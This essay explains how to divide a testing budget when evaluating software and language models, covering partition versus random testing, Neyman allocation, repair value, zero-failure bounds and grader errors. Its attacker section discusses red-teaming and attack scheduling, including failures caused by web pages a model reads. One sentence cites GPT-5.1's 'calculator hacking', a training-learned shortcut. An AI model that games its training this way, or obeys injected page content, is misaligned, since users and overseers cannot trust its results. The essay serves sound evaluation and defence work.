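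Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. In one case, a program had 25 classes of input, and partition testing tried one input from each. For each class, the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all the inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Random testing therefore takes less effort overall if the classes are hard to work out.

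In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) suspected that the simulation was unfair to partition testing because its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than released software should, and the classes that failed most were no rarer than the others. Changing the number of classes and their failure rates made little difference. But when they made failure-prone classes rarer among random inputs, random testing's effectiveness fell from about 90% to 77% of partition testing's. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by testing more heavily where failures are likely. They therefore proposed extra tests for code with a history of failure, code changed late, and code by a project's least experienced programmer.

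Weyuker and Jeng (1991) studied the same question mathematically in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. As Chen and colleagues explain, partition testing works well when it groups failing inputs together, but it can be many times worse than random testing if it rarely samples the classes that contain the failures. It is never worse than random testing if all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and colleagues extended this guarantee to classes of unequal size, provided each class gets tests in proportion to its size. Under certain conditions, no other allocation guarantees this wherever the failures lie.

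Sampling in proportion to traffic gives ordinary messages 99,900 of 100,000 tests and unusual messages 100. The chance of finding a failure is then 10.4%, about the same as with random testing. An even split raises it to 99.4%. If the tester is wrong and unusual messages never fail, the even split lowers the chance from 9.5% to 4.9%. Acting on a guess about where failures are common therefore gains far more if the guess is right than it loses if the guess is wrong, as long as the tester doesn't spend the whole budget on it.

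### Estimating the overall failure rate

A developer who wants to know how often users will meet a failure needs to measure both parts and weight the results by traffic. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide the tests so that the estimate varies as little as possible. Each part gets tests in proportion to

share of traffic × standard deviation of the results within the part.

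For a test that either passes or fails, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about √p when failures are rare. In the example:

| Part | Share of traffic | Standard deviation | Product | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 99% |
| Unusual | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1% |

Unusual messages get ten times as many tests as they would if tests were divided in proportion to traffic, because their failure rate is 100 times as high, which makes the standard deviation ten times as high. Ordinary messages still get almost the whole budget.

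In this example, Neyman allocation improves only slightly on plain random sampling. It needs about 84 million tests to bring the standard error down to 10% of the failure rate, compared with 91 million for random sampling and 165 million for an even split. With only 100,000 tests, the standard error is nearly three times the failure rate even under the best division, so a developer with that budget can't measure the rate usefully.

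If tests cost more in one part than in another, the formula divides each part's share by the square root of the cost of one test in that part, according to *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026). If unusual messages need expert graders who cost 100 times as much, the share for those messages falls about tenfold, back to roughly their share of traffic.

The formula also requires standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a two-step procedure that treats each test question as its own part. The evaluator first runs a few trials of every question to estimate how much its results vary, then uses Neyman's formula to allocate the remaining trials.

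This procedure can go wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 tests of each part. The tests have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in the unusual part, but only a 1% chance in the ordinary part. If they find none in the ordinary part, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns every remaining test to the unusual part. The developer would then estimate a failure rate of about one in 10 million, which is one-eleventh of the true rate.

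Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that rely on a small first sample can have more than ten times the error of the best allocation. Their own method accounts for uncertainty in the measured variance. Before each test, it draws a plausible variance for every part from a probability distribution that is wide when the part has had few tests. It then chooses the part where one more test would reduce the variance of the estimate most if those draws were correct. A part with few tests sometimes gets a high draw, so the method returns to it. On a collection of online comments, its error was within about 8% of the error achievable with perfect knowledge of the variances.

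In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a smaller model to predict where a larger model's results will vary. They ask the smaller model each question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers disagree. They then add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation so that every group gets some of the labels. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling. However, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result can't exceed 0.5, so with this constant no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be tested as another. This mild adjustment suits benchmarks on which models often fail, but the study doesn't show how well it works for failures as rare as those in the example.

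A precise estimate may also be the wrong goal if the developer has to decide whether to release an update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies a test that accumulates evidence through a series of bets on the update. A prompt that could count heavily against the update limits how large the bets can safely be, especially if the evaluator rarely labels it. Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of an estimate, can give such prompts too few labels and slow the decision.

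### Repairing failures and reducing harm

Developers usually want to repair the failures they find, so the number of failures found matters less than how often the repaired system fails. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared testing methods on this basis. They assumed that a program has several separate failure regions, that testers notice every failure, and that each repair removes exactly one region. If region i has a failure rate qᵢ in actual use and one test hits it with probability dᵢ, the expected failure rate after T tests and the resulting repairs is

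Σ qᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^T.

Random tests drawn from the operational profile hit each region as often as users do (dᵢ = qᵢ). Targeted tests are better if they hit every region more often than users do. They can be worse if they mostly hit regions that users seldom reach. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing failures but hardly improve the program.

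In one example, a program has one large failure region, which 1% of real inputs hit, and five small ones, which 0.1% hit each. The developers want a total failure rate of at most 1%, so they have to remove either the large region or all five small ones. A tester with good intuition runs six tests. One has a 1% chance of hitting the large region, and the others each have a 50% chance of hitting a different small one. These tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for six random tests. But they have only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for the random tests.

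We can apply the same reasoning to the traffic example. Suppose that all the ordinary failures have one cause, that all the unusual ones have another, and that one observed failure is enough to find and repair its cause. These are the expected results of 100,000 tests:

| Ordinary tests | Unusual tests | Failures prevented per billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 95 |
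| 76,200 | 23,800 | 164 |

The mixed division does best because unusual tests soon become less valuable. At first, an unusual test prevents ten times as many failures on average as an ordinary one. After about 23,000 unusual tests, the tester has probably found the cause, and the two kinds of test are equally valuable. From then on, the best division is about 100 ordinary tests for every unusual one. A developer who can run only 20,000 tests should therefore use them all at the edge, while one who can run a million should use about 97% of them inside.

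The result depends heavily on how many failures share a cause. If the 999 ordinary failures all had different causes, repairing one would prevent only one failure per billion messages, and 100,000 ordinary tests would prevent about 0.1 failures per billion. The tester would do much better at the edge, even though most failures would still be inside. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking shows that one behavior learned in training can cause many ordinary failures, but nobody has established how common such shared causes are.

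Frankl and colleagues count all failures equally, but suggest applying their method separately to failures of different severity. For a part of the traffic with a single repairable cause, the harm that n tests prevent is on average

w × p × s × r × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ],

where w is the part's share of traffic, p its failure rate, s the harm from one failure, and r the fraction of failures that a repair would remove. If an unusual failure is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the two parts cause about the same total harm. If it is 100 times as harmful and repairs work equally well in both parts, the best division gives the unusual part about 69,000 of 100,000 tests instead of 23,800. A developer should also subtract the cost of repairs, including any useful answers that a model stops giving because of them.

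The testing method with the best average result may still leave a few very bad systems. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, modelled a population of programs, each with up to ten large failure regions and 20 small ones. Their targeted tests were equally likely to hit any region, whatever its size. After 16,384 tests, targeted and random testing left the same average failure rate, but about 10% of programs still contained a large failure region after targeted testing, compared with practically none after random testing. After twice as many tests, targeted testing had a much better average than random testing, but 1.2% of its programs still had a large region. A developer who mainly wants to avoid an unusually bad release may therefore prefer random tests even if targeted ones do better on average.

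### Resisting an attacker

An attacker chooses which messages to send, so the traffic shares no longer matter. Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts before the developer closes the account, and picks messages at random from whichever part fails more often. Repairs that help ordinary users may then do nothing to stop the attacker:

| Repair | Failures per billion user messages | Attacker's chance of success |
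|---|---|---|
| None | 1,099 | 9.5% |
| Ordinary failure rate cut a hundredfold | 110 | 9.5% |
| Unusual failure rate cut a hundredfold | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The defender should test the inputs that are easiest to attack, and move to others once those are no easier to attack than the rest. A real attacker learns from failed attempts and can reuse a successful prompt, so success rates from random sampling understate the danger. Red teams can measure it better by running the attacks themselves.

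When the goal is to defend against attackers, only inputs that an attacker can reach matter. If a failure requires a particular system prompt, an attacker who can only send user messages can't cause it. Someone who can edit a web page that the model reads may be able to cause failures that an ordinary user can't. Attackers can also send ordinary inputs, so this goal doesn't always favour searching the edge.

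The defender also has to divide the budget among attack methods. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) considers attacks that look for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. It divides a fixed number of queries among several of these attacks so that together they come as close as possible to the best result any of them could achieve. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), past success rates were a good guide to which attacks to try first, and matching attacks to each request also helped. When the target model or its defences changed, results from the current test corrected the outdated ranking. Jones and colleagues apply their forecasts to a similar choice between red-teaming models.

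### What a clean result proves

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if no test fails, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. After 100 operations without a certain complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

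In the traffic example, 100,000 random messages without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 30 in a million, while the true rate is about 1.1 in a million. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that about 4.6 million random tests must pass to show, with 99% confidence, that a program fails less than once in a million runs. If a tester instead divides the inputs into 100 classes and runs one test from each, 100 passes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 25.

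A targeted search that finds no failures can't show that the overall failure rate is low. If 100,000 unusual messages all pass, the failure rate among unusual messages is probably below 3 in 100,000, but the rate in the other 99.9% of traffic remains unknown. Testing only ordinary messages leaves out just the unusual 0.1%. Even if every test passed, though, the developer couldn't show an overall rate below 1 in 1,000, because all the unusual messages might fail.

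A search can still provide evidence if the developer knows how often it finds a flaw when one exists. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model known to have the flaw. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, perhaps because its judge is too strict, the ratio is only 1.5.

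The number of independent trials can also be much smaller than the number of prompts. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of 100 prompts as one trial if the expert chose each prompt in the light of earlier answers. Prompts written from the same template also tend to pass or fail together. If m prompts share each template and their results have a correlation of ρ, Kaur divides the number of prompts by

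1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A developer shouldn't use the 3/n bound as an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can backfire when used in later decisions. For instance, if 100,000 tests of one part and 1,000 tests of another all pass, the bounds are 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 1,000. A developer who ranked the parts by these bounds would conclude that the second was 100 times as dangerous, though the only known difference is that it had fewer tests.

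### An adaptive procedure

A tester seldom knows the failure rates in advance, and each repair changes them. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, targeted testing gave the more reliable program until about 1,300 tests, after which random testing did better. They point out that a tester won't know when this switch occurs. A reasonable procedure is therefore to start with a mixture and adjust it as results come in:

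1. Divide the inputs into parts using features that are visible before a test, such as language, length and topic, and measure each part's share of recent traffic.
2. Draw about half of the first tests at random from real traffic and spread the rest over the parts that seem risky.
3. For each part, record the number of tests, the confirmed failures and the cost.
4. Send most of the next batch where it will help the chosen goal most.
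5. Keep drawing a fixed share of every batch, say a fifth, at random from all traffic.
6. After a repair, test again, and count only the tests run since the last change towards a 3/n bound.

For the fourth step, the calculations above lead to a different rule for each goal. Here c is the cost of one test, n is the number of tests already run in the part, and the other letters have the same meaning as before:

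| Goal | Send the next test to the part with the highest |
|---|---|
| Finding any failure | p / c |
| Estimating the overall rate | w²p / [c n(n + 1)] |
| Reducing harm | w p² s r (1 − p)ⁿ / c |
| Resisting an attacker | chance that an attacker with a realistic budget succeeds |

The tester should not set p to zero just because no failure has occurred. Adding half a failure and one test to each part's counts avoids this. In the earlier case, where 10,000 unusual tests had produced one failure and 10,000 ordinary tests none, the estimated rates become 1.5 and 0.5 in 10,000. Neyman's formula then gives the ordinary part 99.8% of the tests instead of none. Both estimates are still rough, so the tester should update them after each batch.

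The random tests in the fifth step are meant to find pockets of failure that nobody suspected, much like the ordinary samples in a defensive mixture. In the example, if 20,000 of the 100,000 tests are random and the rest go to the unusual part, the chance of finding a failure is still above 99.9%. Those 20,000 tests have an 86% chance of finding an unsuspected pocket that affects one message in 10,000, but only a 2% chance if it affects one in a million. For rarer pockets, testers need either a far larger random sample or a way to search for them directly. Within each part, testers can use quality-diversity search to keep the tests varied, and fuzzers' methods for estimating residual risk to check whether new kinds of failure are still appearing.

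### Wrong parts, changing traffic and unreliable grades

The tester may divide the inputs by the wrong features. Suppose that all the failures on ordinary messages come from one kind of multiple-choice question, which makes up 0.1% of those messages. The model then fails on these questions once in 1,000 tries, ten times as often as on the unusual messages, but the average failure rate for ordinary messages is too low to reveal this. Among 100,000 random ordinary messages, only about 100 are questions of this kind. If the tester had made these questions a separate part, 1,000 tests of that part would have had a 63% chance of finding a failure.

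Dividing the inputs into the wrong parts does less harm when the goal is to estimate the overall failure rate than when it is to find and repair failures. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average for any division of the inputs, provided that every part gets at least one test and inputs are sampled at random within each part. A poor division only makes the estimate less precise. To find and repair failures, the tester has to correct the division. When a random test fails, the tester should look for what is distinctive about the input, test similar inputs, and make them a new part if they fail unusually often.

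Traffic can also change after the tests. If unusual messages grow from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, then out of every billion messages, unusual ones cause about 1,000 failures and ordinary ones cause 990. The overall failure rate nearly doubles, and the break-even ratio falls from 999 to 99. A developer who recorded the results for each part can calculate the new rate without further tests, as long as the mix of messages within each part hasn't changed. A new product may have no traffic to measure. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on the operational profile when looking for faults. Another is that different users may use the same software in different ways.

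Grading errors distort measured failure rates most where failures are rarest. Suppose an automatic judge catches every real failure but also flags one good answer in 10,000. In 100,000 ordinary tests, it flags about ten good answers and an average of 0.1 real failures. In 100,000 unusual tests, it flags about ten good answers and ten real failures. The model then appears to fail only about twice as often on unusual inputs as on ordinary ones, when it actually fails 100 times as often, so any of the rules above will divide the budget badly.

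People can easily correct this error by checking all the flagged answers, since there are only about 30 among 200,000. Failures that the judge misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the answers that passed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, 100,000 clean results show that the failure rate is below 6 in 100,000 rather than below 3 in 100,000. To measure how many failures the judge misses, people have to grade some of the passed answers too. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in experiments where human coders check part of the material, and uses Neyman allocation to decide how many items to check in each group. But if only one passed answer in a million is a real failure, a random check of 1,000 will almost certainly find none. The developer can instead give the judge answers that are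 known to be bad and count how many it misses, although the judge may do better or worse on real failures.
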